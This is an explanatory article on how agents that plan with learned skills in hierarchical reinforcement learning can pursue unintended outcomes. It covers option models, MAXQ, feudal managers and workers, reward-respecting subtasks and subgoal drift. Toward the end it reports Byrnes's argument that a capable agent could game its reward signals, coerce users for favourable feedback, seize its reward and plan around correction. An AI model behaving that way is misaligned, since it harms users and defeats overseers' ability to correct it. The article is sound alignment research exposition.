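# Misalignment in agents that plan with learned skills

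## How an agent plans with learned skills

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Most such agents choose one small action at a time. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, the agent also learns skills, which are ways of behaving that run for many time steps, and chooses among them. Researchers call this temporal abstraction because it treats a long stretch of behaviour as one unit. A robot that can already cross a room, open a door and climb stairs can plan a route through a building by choosing a dozen skills instead of many thousands of motor commands.

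Planning with learned skills requires a person or an algorithm to decide which skills exist, what each one is for, and when it stops. Each of these decisions adds a way the agent can end up pursuing something its designers didn't intend, even if the reward for the whole task is exactly right.

### States, rewards and options

*Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, starts from the standard setting. At each time step, the agent is in some state s, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action given the state. The agent aims to maximise the sum of its rewards over time, with later rewards reduced by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, delaying a reward of 10 by two steps reduces its discounted value to 8.1. The value of a state, V(s), is the discounted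 sum of rewards the agent can expect from that state onward. An action with a low immediate reward can therefore be worth taking if it leads to a state with a high value.

In 1999 Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh formally defined skills as "options". An option has three parts: a set of states in which it may start, a policy that picks the actions while it runs, and a stopping rule β(s), the probability that it ends on reaching state s. For example, the option "go to the doorway" may start anywhere in the room, its policy steers towards the doorway, and β is 1 in the doorway and 0 everywhere else. "Option" and "skill" are now used as synonyms, as in *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (2026). A single action also fits the definition, as an option that always stops after one step, so an agent can choose from one set that contains both single actions and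 longer skills. In practice, people often simplify the parts they are not studying, for example by letting every option start anywhere or end after a fixed number of steps.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) describes how an agent usually runs its options. A high-level policy picks an option, whose own policy then picks every action. After each step, the option ends with probability β, and the high-level policy chooses again only when it ends. This is commonly called call-and-return, after the way a computer program calls a subroutine. The high-level policy therefore decides at irregular intervals, perhaps three steps apart and perhaps three hundred, and cannot intervene in between. Some agents also permit interruption, which lets the high-level policy choose again before the option's own rule would end it.

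### Planning with predictions of skills

To plan is to work out, by calculation and without acting, which choice would turn out best. For that the agent needs a prediction of what each choice leads to. The prediction for a single action consists of a reward and a next state. An option needs something a little richer, since it may run for any number of steps and collect reward all the way. Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define an option model with two parts. Write K for the number of steps until the option stops, and R₁, R₂ and so on for the rewards along the way. The reward part is the expected discounted reward that the option collects when it starts in state s:

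r(s,o) = expected value of [ R₁ + γR₂ + … + γ^(K−1) R_K ]

The other part covers where the option ends up. For each possible stopping state s′, it adds up the chances of stopping there after one step, two steps and so on, each shrunk by the discount for that many steps:

p(s′|s,o) = sum over t of γ^t × Pr(the option stops at step t, in state s′)

The notation looks like a probability, but the numbers add up to less than 1 because they are discounted for the time the skill takes. The value of the state a skill reaches therefore counts for less when the skill is slow. Because the model already includes this discount, the planner needs no separate record of how long each skill takes.

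With these two parts the planning equation is short:

V(s) = max over o of [ r(s,o) + sum over s′ of p(s′|s,o) V(s′) ]

The value of a state is the highest expected return from any available option, including the reward collected while the option runs and the value of the state where it stops. The agent starts with arbitrary values and uses this rule to update one state after another until the values converge. This is value iteration, an old method from operations research, extended to choose among options rather than only actions.

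Suppose a delivery robot on the ground floor has to reach an office door upstairs, a state worth 10, and γ is 0.9. The robot has two skills. "Take the stairs" lasts two steps, gives a reward of −1 at each, and always ends at the door. Its reward part is −1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.9 and its stopping part for the door is 0.9² = 0.81, so its total is −1.9 + 0.81 × 10 = 6.2. "Take the lift" lasts three steps and gives a reward of 0 at each. It ends at the door with probability 0.8 and on the wrong floor, a state worth 4, with probability 0.2. Its reward part is 0, and its stopping parts are 0.8 × 0.9³ = 0.5832 for the door and 0.2 × 0.9³ = 0.1458 for the wrong floor, so its total is 0.5832 × 10 + 0.1458 × 4, or about 6.42. The robot takes the lift because its total is higher, and the ground floor is worth 6.42. If the wrong floor were worth 2 instead of 4, the lift's total would be 6.12 and the robot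 would take the stairs.

The comparison used five numbers about the two skills: −1.9 and 0.81 for the stairs, and 0, 0.583 and 0.146 for the lift. It didn't use either skill's policy. Suppose the lift skill is fast because it shuts the doors on people who are trying to get out. If the reward doesn't depend on this, the five numbers and the plan stay the same. A skill's behaviour along the way affects the plan only through its effect on the reward, the stopping place or the time taken.

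Planning with skills takes less computation than planning one action at a time. Klissarov and colleagues point out that a sequence of hundreds of single steps may shrink to a handful of decisions, and that errors in the model have fewer chances to accumulate because the planner applies the model fewer times. They also note that an agent confined to a fixed set of skills may be unable to produce the best behaviour. For example, a door-opening skill may fail on a stuck door that needs an unusual push and jiggle, because the skill doesn't include that movement. Letting the planner choose single actions as well as skills removes this limit in principle, but gives it more options to search.

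### Managers and workers

A list with one entry per skill is impractical when the agent might need to reach any of a million places. Another design replaces the list with two learned policies, a manager and a worker. The manager sets a subgoal, the worker acts to reach it, and after a while the manager sets another. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits this "feudal" approach to Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton, who in 1992 described managers that learn to assign tasks to sub-managers that learn to carry them out.

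The manager-worker form is closely related to options, and Klissarov and colleagues describe a subgoal as one kind of name for an option. A single worker policy takes in the state and the subgoal, and behaves differently for each subgoal. The subgoal can be a state to reach, a direction to move in, a sentence, or a vector of numbers whose meaning the agent learned in training. A robot with a language model for a manager might plan in phrases such as "reach the stairs" and "descend to the first floor". Klissarov and colleagues see this as a reason to hope that people could follow such an agent's reasoning and correct it. Phrases are easier for people to read than learned vectors, but the worker may not do what people take a phrase to mean.

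The manager usually learns from the main reward, the one for the task as a whole, while the worker learns from a subtask reward, such as one for getting close to the subgoal. A subtask reward that the agent computes for itself, rather than receiving it from the task, is called an intrinsic reward. *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (2025) has the same division under other names, with a controller that picks among option policies and an intrinsic reward for each policy. It also lists earlier alternatives. Some researchers wrote the option policies by hand and let the agent learn only when to use them. Others picked goal states and rewarded each option for getting nearer to its own. Still others trained both levels together on the task reward alone. Training this way avoids the risk of getting a subtask reward wrong, but the options can degenerate into single actions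 or into one option that never ends.

### From subtask to plan

Sutton and colleagues call the usual sequence of steps STOMP, for subtask, option, model, planning. Someone poses a subtask, and the agent learns an option that solves it, learns a model of what the option does, and plans with the model. All four steps were in the 1999 paper on options. In their 2022 paper, Sutton and colleagues run the steps one after another for simplicity, but they would like an agent to run them all at once, for as long as it runs.

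Their definition of a subtask is worth having exactly, because it shows how little it takes to say what a skill is for. A subtask consists of two functions. One, c(s), gives the amount to add at every step. The other, z(s), gives a final amount for stopping in state s. To solve the subtask is to find the policy and the stopping rule that make this as large as possible:

expected value of [ c(S₁) + γc(S₂) + … + γ^(K−1) c(S_K) + γ^(K−1) z(S_K) ]

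If c is the main reward and the option cannot stop early, the subtask is the same as the main task. If c is −1 at every step and the option can stop only at a chosen place, the agent learns a skill that takes the shortest path there. If c includes a measure of novelty, it learns a skill that seeks novelty. According to the paper, methods for discovering options differ only in how they define c and z. If a skill has the wrong purpose, the error is therefore in c or z, unless training failed to produce the behavior they specify.

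The paper's running example is a grid of 72 cells that form two rooms. The start is in one room, the goal is in the other, and a single gap, the hallway, connects them. The agent receives a reward of +1 for reaching the goal and -1 for each step in a grey field between the start and the hallway. The subtask is to reach the hallway. To learn its models, the agent moved at random for 50,000 steps and used that experience to learn to predict what each option would do, including the hallway option, which it never deliberately ran. After about 20,000 steps, the models were good enough for nearly optimal plans.

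In this example, the researchers chose the hallway. Lintunen and Machado (2026) write in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* that this is still common, and that when today's deep reinforcement learning systems work on several time scales, their designers have usually engineered the levels. Their own agent, Wayfarer, finds its skills without such help. It learns features of the screen that change slowly as the agent moves about, so a large change in one often means that the agent has passed between two regions with few routes between them. For each feature, it trains two options, one rewarded for raising the feature and the other for lowering it. A separate network learns from the game score when to use each option. Among agents that learn from a single stream of experience, Wayfarer has the best results to date on ten Atari games known for hard exploration or long-delayed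 reward, with its largest gains in games such as *Montezuma's Revenge*. It does not complete the full STOMP sequence, because it learns how much reward to expect after calling an option but does not predict where the option will stop.

### OaK, a proposal for endless skills

Richard Sutton wants the agent to carry out the whole sequence without a designer. His proposal is called OaK, for "options and knowledge", where the knowledge is the agent's models of its options. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), the page for a talk that summer, lists three special properties. Every component keeps learning for as long as the agent runs. Every learned weight has its own step size, which the agent tunes from experience. The agent also adds a step before STOMP, in which it constructs a new feature of the world and then sets itself the subtask of attaining that feature. The Decoder's *Richard Sutton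 says the AI industry has "lost its way"* describes a loop in which features that help with planning become raw material for more abstract features, limited only by the available computing power.

At MIT in May 2026, Sutton illustrated the idea with a video of a baby going from toy to toy, finding out what each could do. The agent must also make up its own problems. *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), in The Tech, reports him as saying, "In no way are all possible sub-problems built in." Two months later, according to a Chinese-language report by 胡 (2026), *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*, Sutton spoke of giving the agent complete power to define subproblems. The designers of an OaK agent would write the main reward and the learning rules, while the agent would keep adding to its own list of subtasks. A person checking the agent could therefore never read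 a complete list, as they can in the two-room grid, where there is only one subtask.

Nobody has built such an agent. In the MIT lecture, Sutton said the main obstacle was the lack of reliable continual learning. Ordinary deep networks that keep training may forget what they learned or lose the ability to learn more. Researchers also need a way to generate new features from existing ones. Sutton said there were no large-scale examples to show because both were missing. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he went further and said the field had no examples at all of an agent that learns a model and then plans with it. Javed, a former student of Sutton's, immediately narrowed the claim: "At least not with self-discovered abstractions." Even this narrower claim seems too strong for small problems, though it is much more plausible for large ones. In a four-room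 grid, Sutton and his colleagues learned models of options that an algorithm had generated, then planned with them.

Sutton and Javed left the AI firm Keen Technologies to pursue the programme at their own company, Oak Lab, which they founded in July 2026, as BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reported. The lab's first research post is about how a network should divide the credit for its predictions among its weights, according to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*. This is groundwork for continual learning and does not yet involve options. OaK therefore provides no evidence about how an agent that endlessly creates its own subtasks would behave, though it makes clear that a leading figure in the field aims to build such agents.

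### Four things that can come apart

The two-room grid shows how a learned skill can fail to carry out the designers' intention. Suppose the agent delivers parcels and the grey field is wet concrete. The designers want the parcel to arrive and the concrete to stay unmarked, so the main reward is +1 for arrival and −1 for every step on the concrete. If they choose the shortest-path version of the subtask reward, it is −1 for every step of any kind until the agent reaches the hallway, and the agent learns a skill that takes it straight across the concrete.

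The main reward can differ from what the designers intend in any reinforcement learning agent, with or without skills. If the designers had forgotten to penalize stepping on one corner of the concrete, the agent could leave footprints there even if every part of it worked perfectly. A mismatch between the main reward and a subtask's reward can occur only in agents that have subtasks. In the example, the main reward is right, and the harm comes from a subtask that leaves out part of it. (Sutton and colleagues recommend "reward-respecting" subtasks, which include the main reward in the subtask's reward.) Lastly, a skill may not do what its subtask reward encourages. Training may have been too short, or it may have taken place only in rooms with the hallway on the right, so that the skill learned to go right and fails when the hallway is elsewhere.

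An agent with a bad skill can still plan well. Sutton and colleagues gave their planner an accurate model of the shortest-path option and kept single actions available. The planner still found the best route, which went around the field, but it took longer to find it. They present the example as a question of planning speed, and for that agent it was. An agent with a poor model, or with no single actions available, would have had less protection from the bad skill.

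The same grid also shows the difference between misalignment, which is the systematic pursuit of an outcome other than the intended one, and incompetence, which is failure to achieve an outcome. When Sutton and colleagues trained the option that takes account of the grey field, its estimated value at the start state first fell below zero, because a nearly random policy kept wandering into the field. With more training the value rose to about 0.895, the best possible. Early in training, this skill could not be distinguished from the shortest-path skill just by checking whether the agent had entered the field, since both enter it. With further training, the half-trained skill learns to go around the field, while the shortest-path skill learns to cross it more reliably and with fewer wasted steps.

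The test is less practical outside a grid. It takes time, the harm continues during the test, and it works best when somebody knows what the skill's subtask was. If the agent created the subtask itself from a feature that no person has named, an observer may see the skill improve steadily without being able to tell what it is getting better at.

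## Subtask rewards that leave out part of the task

A skill can be the best solution to its own subtask and still make the agent's overall behaviour worse, because the subtask's reward leaves out part of the task. The reward may ignore what happens along the way. For example, a skill rewarded only for taking the shortest path to the hallway may lead the agent through wet concrete. The reward may also ignore how the state where the skill ends affects the rest of the task, which is easier to overlook.

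### Optimal part by part

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) names two standards that a hierarchical agent can meet. In MAXQ, a programmer divides a task into a tree of subtasks, and the agent learns a policy for each one. The running example is a taxi. Its whole job is at the top of the tree, followed by subtasks such as fetching the passenger, then navigation, then single actions. Each action has a reward of −1, and a delivery adds 20. If the passenger is one move away and the destination is seven moves beyond that, the job takes ten actions, including the pickup and drop-off, so the starting state has a value of 10. MAXQ stores that value in pieces: −1 for the next move, 0 for the rest of the navigation, −1 for the pickup, and 12 for everything after it. The agent can then reuse what it has learned about navigation wherever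 that subtask occurs.

The tree also restricts the agent, because a subtask can act only by running the subtasks below it until they stop. A policy is hierarchically optimal if it earns the most reward of all the policies the tree permits. It is recursively optimal if each subtask's policy is the best one for that subtask's own reward, given the policies of the subtasks below. In MAXQ, a subtask's own reward is the main reward it collects while running, plus an amount the programmer sets for the state where it stops.

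In Dietterich's maze, a robot in the left of two rooms has to reach a goal in the right one, and each move gives a reward of −1. An upper and a lower door connect the rooms. The programmer sets one subtask for leaving the left room, which may end at either door with no added reward or penalty at either, and another for going to the goal. The goal is two moves from the upper door and six from the lower. A robot that starts three moves from the lower door and five from the upper leaves by the lower door, because that is the quickest way out, and needs nine moves in all. The upper door would have taken seven. The robot makes this mistake wherever the lower door is nearer by one, two or three moves. Each skill is optimal for its own subtask, so the policy is recursively optimal, but it isn't hierarchically optimal.

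In this maze the exit subtask already includes the main reward, since it counts every move, and leaves out only the difference between the doors. If the programmer adds −2 for stopping at the upper door and −6 for the lower, the same learning method finds the best route. But those two numbers are the solution to the rest of the maze, so a programmer who knew them would have little left to learn. Dietterich describes an earlier algorithm by Dean and Lin that starts with guesses at such numbers and corrects them after each solution. It reaches hierarchical optimality, but it has to solve the problem repeatedly, which may take as long as solving it without subtasks.

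Other researchers pass the missing information down to the subtask. Schultink, Cavallo and Parkes, in *Economic Hierarchical Q-Learning*, have the parent subtask give its child a subsidy that reflects how much the child's result is worth. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) points out that a MAXQ designer can make the relevant facts, such as the destination, an input to the subtask, so that the skill can use them to pick its exit. Adding these inputs gives up part of the appeal of recursive optimality, which is that an agent can learn a context-free skill once and use it anywhere. The agent has more cases to learn when an exit skill depends on the destination.

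Dietterich's second version of the maze causes a more serious failure than a wasted move or two. The robot can now also move west, and the programmer defines the right-hand subtask as finished when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the room. Dietterich calls this "a very natural definition", since the left-hand subtask has nearly the same one. But from most of the right room, a door is closer than the goal, so the robot leaves by the nearest door, the left-hand skill sends it back in, and the cycle repeats forever. Each skill completes its subtask in the fewest possible moves, yet the robot never reaches the goal and reliably pursues an outcome nobody intended, which is leaving the room. Counting only the goal as success fixes the problem. Dietterich found such mistakes easy to make and warned that they can be hard to avoid in more complex domains.

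### Reward hiding

Dayan and Hinton's *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* leaves the higher goal out of subtask rewards on purpose, whereas Dietterich's programmer left out the value of the doors by default. The agent has several levels of managers, and only the lowest level moves. Under a rule called reward hiding, a manager rewards its worker for carrying out an order even if the order was a mistake. A worker that misses its subgoal gets nothing, even if it happens to achieve the manager's own goal.

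Reward hiding is meant to help the agent learn. Early in training the managers give poor orders, so a worker rewarded only when the whole agent succeeded would have almost nothing to learn from. With reward hiding, the lower levels can become good at moving around before the agent has ever found the goal. A companion rule, information hiding, keeps each level's problem small by giving the worker no access to its manager's task and the manager no record of how the worker carried out an order.

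Dayan and Hinton tested this in a maze of 32 by 32 squares, which they divided into quarters, then divided each quarter the same way, and so on. A manager could order a move north, south, east or west at its own scale, or a search of the current region. They compared the agent with ordinary Q-learning, which learns a value for each action in each state. The feudal agent was slower at first, because it wasted many small moves on impossible orders, but was much faster later. The pattern was similar when they moved the goal, because the workers' skills were still useful. Dayan and Hinton had done little to tune either method, and they advise care in reading the curves. Even after training, the agent moved north from one square where south was better, which they attribute to the way they had divided the maze.

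### Is it enough to align the top level?

Reward hiding invites a hopeful argument about safety. If every worker just carries out orders, people need to check only the level where the orders start. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. The top level's reward matches what the designers intend.
2. Every lower level learns to reach the subgoals it receives.
3. Anything that matters about how a worker reaches a subgoal affects what the level above learns.
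4. When a worker's way of reaching a subgoal is bad, the level above has something better to choose.
5. Therefore, if the top level is aligned, the whole agent is.

We can assume for now that the top level's reward matches the designers' intentions. There is some mathematical support for the idea that workers learn to obey their managers. AIhub's *Theoretical remarks on feudal hierarchies and reinforcement learning* (2024) presents a proof by Diogo Carvalho and two colleagues that Q-learning converges to the correct solution at every level of a feudal hierarchy. A manager's environment changes during training, because the same order has different results as the worker improves. Carvalho and his colleagues showed that these changes are smooth, and that Q-learning still converges in an environment that is itself settling down. "Correct" here must mean correct by each level's own reward, and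 the convergence is only guaranteed in the long run. The proof therefore supports the claim that workers eventually obey, but it doesn't show whether their obedience does any good.

The claim about what the upper level learns is weaker. Dayan and Hinton say that a manager must be able to tell when its order has been fulfilled, and needs "some measure of the actual cost". In their maze that measure is the length of the path, so a manager could not distinguish between two workers that took equally long paths, even if one of them had broken something on the way. Their managers also update their value estimates only when every level below did as ordered, so damage done during a failed attempt would never affect those estimates. A manager that learns from the main reward is better placed to learn about damage, because a penalty that arrives while the worker is acting lowers the manager's total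 reward. But the manager receives only that total, which includes penalties only for harms that the main reward counts.

The argument fails at the fourth premise, and Dietterich's first maze is the counterexample. The top level there has exactly the right reward, both skills reach their subgoals perfectly, and every move is counted. The robot still takes the wrong door because the top level has only one skill for leaving the room and cannot choose which door it uses. Ties cause a milder version of this problem. Several policies can be equally good for a subtask but leave the agent in different places, which may matter a great deal for the level above. MAXQ breaks ties in a fixed, arbitrary order, so the parent subtask gets whichever policy comes first.

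An aligned top level is therefore necessary but not sufficient. How much the shortfall matters depends on what else the top level can choose.

### With and without single actions

In the two-room grid, reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and each grey step gives a reward of -1. Sutton and colleagues set the discount at 0.99. The best route goes around the field and takes 18 steps, twelve to the hallway and six more to the goal, for a return of 0.99^17, or about 0.843. No shortcut through the field can beat that, because reaching the goal at once would add only 0.157, while a single grey step among the first twelve would subtract at least 0.99^11, or about 0.895.

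The shortest-path option still goes through the field, while the reward-respecting option, whose training includes the main reward, goes around it. Sutton and colleagues tested each option separately by adding it to the four single moves the agent could plan with, and averaged the results over 100 runs. Adding the reward-respecting option made planning much faster than with single moves alone, while adding the shortest-path option made it slower, probably because the best plan doesn't use that option.

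The planner still found the optimal policy in every case, so the experiment isn't evidence that a badly chosen subtask makes an agent misbehave.

Now suppose the planner can use only skills, not single moves. The direct route to the hallway takes eight steps, of which the third, fourth and fifth are in the field, and another skill covers the six steps from the hallway to the goal. The penalties come to −(0.99² + 0.99³ + 0.99⁴), about −2.91. The agent reaches the goal on step 14, which adds 0.99^13, about 0.88. The total is roughly −2.03, compared with 0.843 for the way round. The planner predicts this loss correctly but still sends the agent across the field, because it picks the option with the highest value and has only one option. Better models and longer planning wouldn't help, because the agent needs another skill. The problem is at least easy to spot in this case, since a person who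 looked at the planner's estimate would see a start state worth −2.03 and could ask why.

Single actions provably protect an agent from bad skills, at least in small problems. Dietterich reports that Sutton, Precup and Singh proved that an agent learning to choose among a fixed set of options converges to a hierarchically optimal result, and that adding single actions makes it converge to the truly optimal policy. He adds that it is then hard to prove anything about how much the options speed up learning, and that they may slow it down. In practice, the detour that a bad skill misses may also be too long for the planner to find one action at a time. In a feudal agent, the upper managers have no single actions to fall back on.

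Wayfarer, the Atari agent whose skills ignore the game score, is the best evidence that the fallback can work beyond small grids. Its main network learns from the score and can choose single actions as well as skills. Lintunen and Machado compared Wayfarer with a version without skills. After 100 million frames of play, Wayfarer's median score relative to human play was 2.51 times the other version's, and its mean was 1.21 times the other's. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent relied heavily on its skills on entering a new room and shifted to single actions as the room became familiar. The main network was learning a fine-grained policy from the experience the skills collected.

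Skills that ignore the main reward can be very useful if a component that learns from that reward can overrule them and eventually replace them. But the agent still has to run those skills while it learns. In an Atari game, the agent loses a life and some playing time on a disastrous trip. A delivery robot that explored this way would damage wet concrete by walking through it long before it learned to go around.

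### Putting the main reward into the subtask

The reward-respecting subtask addresses the problem at its source. In the notation of the previous section, the amount per step, c, is simply the main reward. The final amount for stopping in state s, when the skill is meant to attain feature number i, is

zᵢ(s) = v̂(s) + xᵢ(s) × (w̄ᵢ − wᵢ)

The agent describes each state by a list of numbers called features. Its current estimate of the state's value for the main task, v̂(s), is a weighted sum of those features, where xᵢ(s) is the amount of feature i in the state and wᵢ is that feature's current weight. The formula takes this estimate and replaces one weight, wᵢ, with w̄ᵢ, a "bonus weight" that comes with the subtask. For the hallway subtask, the feature is 1 in the hallway and 0 everywhere else, and the bonus weight is 1. Stopping in the hallway therefore counts as 1, and stopping anywhere else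 counts as that state's estimated value for the main task. The skill stops when stopping is worth at least as much as continuing.

This covers both kinds of omission. c accounts for the grey field, and v̂ would account for the difference between Dietterich's two doors, so a programmer wouldn't have to guess −2 and −6. But v̂ has to be roughly right first, and it was still at its initial value of zero everywhere when Sutton and colleagues trained their hallway option.

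The bonus deliberately makes the subtask differ from the main task. Without it, the two would be identical, and solving the subtask would add nothing. Sutton and colleagues recommend the bonus for features whose value to the main task varies, so that the agent already has a skill for attaining the feature when it is worth attaining.

The hallway option's behaviour depended on the bonus weight, which was set to 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 in separate training runs. At 1 the option went around the field, at 10 its behaviour was intermediate, and at 100 it took the shortest path, straight through. The invented eight-step route shows why. Crossing the field brings the hallway four steps sooner, so the agent keeps 0.932 of the bonus instead of 0.895, a gain of about 0.037 for each unit of bonus weight. The penalties for crossing are 2.91, so crossing earns more reward overall once the weight exceeds about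 79. A subtask can therefore include the main reward in full and still produce a skill that accepts penalties to reach its subgoal sooner, and whoever sets the bonus weight decides how large those penalties can be.

Sutton and colleagues also tried a larger grid, with four rooms, four hallways and unreliable movement. A move went in the chosen direction with probability 2/3 and in each of the other three with probability 1/9. The rewards and the discount were as before. They trained four reward-respecting options, one for each hallway, all with a bonus weight of 1, and compared them with options from three other methods:

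| Options available alongside single moves | What trains them | Rank in planning speed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-respecting | Main reward plus stopping bonus | 1 |
| Shortest-path | −1 per step to a hallway | 2 |
| Eigenoptions | Changes in features of the grid's layout | 3 |
| Option-critic | Main reward alone, with no subtasks | 4 |

The ranking is less clear than it looks. Planning with single moves alone began more slowly than planning with eigenoptions, then overtook it and finished with slightly the highest estimated value. The researchers doubt that this final lead means much, because the values were the planner's own estimates and some exceeded the highest value possible. The shortest-path options came second although they ignored the grey field, so leaving out part of the reward hurt performance less than it did in the two-room grid. Option-critic, which learns only from the main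 reward, came last. It had learned good behaviour along its usual routes but close to random behaviour in much of the rest of the grid, and the planner sampled states from the whole grid. Even a skill that learns from the main reward needs training in the states where the agent may use it.

The stopping bonus still requires a feature that somebody or something has picked. Tse, Chandrasekar and Machado (2025), in *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, bring the reward in earlier, when the agent works out which skills to have. Eigenoptions come from a map of the environment that treats two states as close if few steps separate them. Tse and colleagues replace the step count with the reward collected on the way, so that each path from one state to another contributes

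(probability of the path) × exp(total reward on the path / λ)

where λ is a positive number that sets how sharply bad paths lose weight. In their grids an ordinary step costs 1 and a step on a red tile costs 20. A five-step path over one red tile totals −24 and a nine-step detour totals −9. With λ at 10, the factors are about 0.09 and 0.41, so the long way round counts as the closer connection if the two paths are equally likely. Options built on this map steered clear of the red tiles and collected more reward during exploration than ordinary eigenoptions did. If every step costs the same, Tse and colleagues prove, the two maps yield the same features and nothing is gained. The option experiments are on small grids, and the method assumes a negative reward in every state except the final ones.

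### When the main reward is wrong

All these repairs copy the main reward into the skills, including its mistakes. If the designers forgot to penalize crossing one corner of the wet concrete, the reward-respecting skills won't be penalized for it either, and training will teach any skill to cross that corner if doing so saves a step.

Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, thinks that mistakes of this sort are the normal case. He criticises a proposal by Sutton and David Silver, another leading reinforcement learning researcher, for agents that learn mostly from their own experience. In the proposal, a neural network combines measured signals into a reward that fits the user's goal. For "improve my fitness", the signals might be heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The combination is then adjusted over time based on the user's satisfaction,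 which is meant to correct any misalignment. Byrnes replies that a capable agent could raise those numbers by forcing the user to exercise, or by strapping the step counter to a paint shaker. He argues that adding the user's feedback to the reward gives the agent a reason to extract good feedback from the user. He also argues that a clever method for choosing among combinations of signals doesn't help if every combination leads to bad behaviour when an agent pursues it hard enough.

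In the comments, one reader thought that human feedback would deal with these examples, since an agent in the formative part of its training couldn't coerce anybody. That reader saw a greater danger in how the agent's values generalise later. Byrnes replied that an agent that keeps learning also keeps finding new strategies, as a chess program may learn that losing the queen is bad and later discover the queen sacrifice. Another reader argued that agents that game their rewards are poor at their jobs, so developers will have to solve the problem to build powerful agents. Byrnes replied that an owner can withhold the reward until the work has proved itself, for example until the money is in the bank. This would make the agent profitable without making it care about the owner, and it would work until the agent could seize the reward for itself. A third reader, offering an argument that Silver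 might make, suggested that developers will have time to find and fix such faults before agents can do irreversible damage. Byrnes doubts this because a good enough planner would treat correction as an obstacle to plan around.

Sutton's public talks address who should control AI, but leave open which reward function would make an agent cooperative. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* quotes him as saying that "so many calls for safety are really calls for centralised control", and in BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* he argues for cooperation among people or machines that pursue different goals.

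Byrnes's argument is about agents far more capable than any in these grids, and none of the experiments here can settle it. But the narrower objection, that a skill whose subtask includes the main reward is only as good as that reward, is sound for agents that plan with skills. This doesn't mean subtasks should ignore the main reward, since the shortest-path skill does that and misses the whole field, including the forgotten corner. People can also correct a shared reward in one place, but the correction doesn't take effect immediately. Each skill keeps its old behaviour until the agent retrains it, and the reward part of each option model keeps predicting the old reward until the agent relearns that part.

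Correcting a single skill is quicker but may achieve nothing. The robot in the previous section has a lift skill that shuts the doors on people. Suppose its designers train a second lift skill with a penalty for doing this. The new skill waits for people to get out and takes four steps instead of three. If the main reward still ignores the effect on people, the planner values the new skill at 5.77 and the old one at 6.42, so the robot keeps using the old one until somebody deletes it.

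## Subgoals whose meaning changes during learning

Unlike the old lift skill, which stays the same until somebody deletes it, a worker that is still learning keeps changing. When the manager and the worker train together, a subgoal that used to take the robot to a doorway may later take it somewhere else. The manager may still choose that subgoal because of results from an earlier version of the worker.

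### What counts as drift

Suppose the manager sets a subgoal g in state s, and the worker acts on it for c steps. Chance plays a part in where the agent ends up, so g leads to a distribution over end states. Srivastava and Jerath (2026), in *S3*, build this distribution from single steps. For each path of c steps that starts in s, they multiply together, for every step, the two probabilities

π(a|s,g) × P(s′|s,a)

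and then add up the results for all the paths that finish in the same state. Here π is the worker's policy, and P is the probability that the environment moves to s′ after action a. Subgoal drift is a change over time in the resulting distribution, p(end state | s, g), while s and g stay the same.

Either factor can cause drift. Training changes π, and a change in the world, such as a stiffer spring on a door, changes P. If subgoals are learned vectors, a third source is the encoder, the network that turns states into vectors and so determines which place or direction a vector stands for. Suppose an encoder turns a position x metres east and y metres north into the vector (x, y), and the worker earns reward for moving in the direction (1, 0). The worker goes east. After more training, the encoder happens to produce (y, x) instead, and the same subgoal now rewards the worker for going north.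 Once the worker has adjusted, it earns as much reward as before, so its reward doesn't reveal the change.

Drift differs from goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns a goal that fits its training and then competently pursues it in situations where it no longer fits. The skill that learned to go right, because the hallway was always on the right, can fail this way in a new room without changing at all. With drift, the same subgoal in the same room takes the robot somewhere new. A change in which subgoal the manager sets in state s also isn't drift, since each subgoal may still lead where it always did.

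Drift isn't bad in itself, because a worker can't improve without it. As the worker learns, subgoals that used to lead to failure start to lead to success.

### What gives a subgoal its meaning in FeUdal Networks

*FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues, 2017) describes FuN, a DeepMind agent that rebuilds Dayan and Hinton's managers and workers with deep networks. FuN turns each observation into a vector s_t, the latent state. The manager produces a goal g_t, a vector of length 1 that represents a direction in the space of latent states. The worker picks the actions. It receives the sum of the recent goals through a linear map with no constant term, so it can't learn to ignore them.

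The manager learns by the rule

change in g_t ∝ A_t × gradient of cos(s_{t+c} − s_t, g_t)

where c is 10 steps. The cosine is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. A_t is the reward the agent collected from time t onwards, minus the amount the manager had predicted. If things went better than predicted, the rule turns the goal towards the direction in which the agent actually moved. If they went worse, it turns the goal away.

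The worker's intrinsic reward uses the same cosine, averaged over the last c goals:

r_t = (1/c) × sum over i from 1 to c of cos(s_t − s_{t−i}, g_{t−i})

If a goal was (1, 0) and the latent state has since moved by (3, 4), that goal contributes 3/5, or 0.6.

In FuN, the manager learns its goals only from where the agent went and how much reward followed. It would have been simpler to train the manager with gradients passed back through the worker's actions. Vezhnevets and colleagues blocked those gradients because training this way would have turned the goals into internal variables with no meaning beyond helping the worker pick its next action.

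The manager's update rule assumes that the worker roughly follows the manager's goals. The rule is an exact policy gradient only if the agent's movements scatter around the goal direction in a particular bell-shaped distribution. Vezhnevets and colleagues expect this condition to become approximately true as the worker learns, so the assumption may be quite wrong early in training. The latent space is also still changing, because the manager learns it too.

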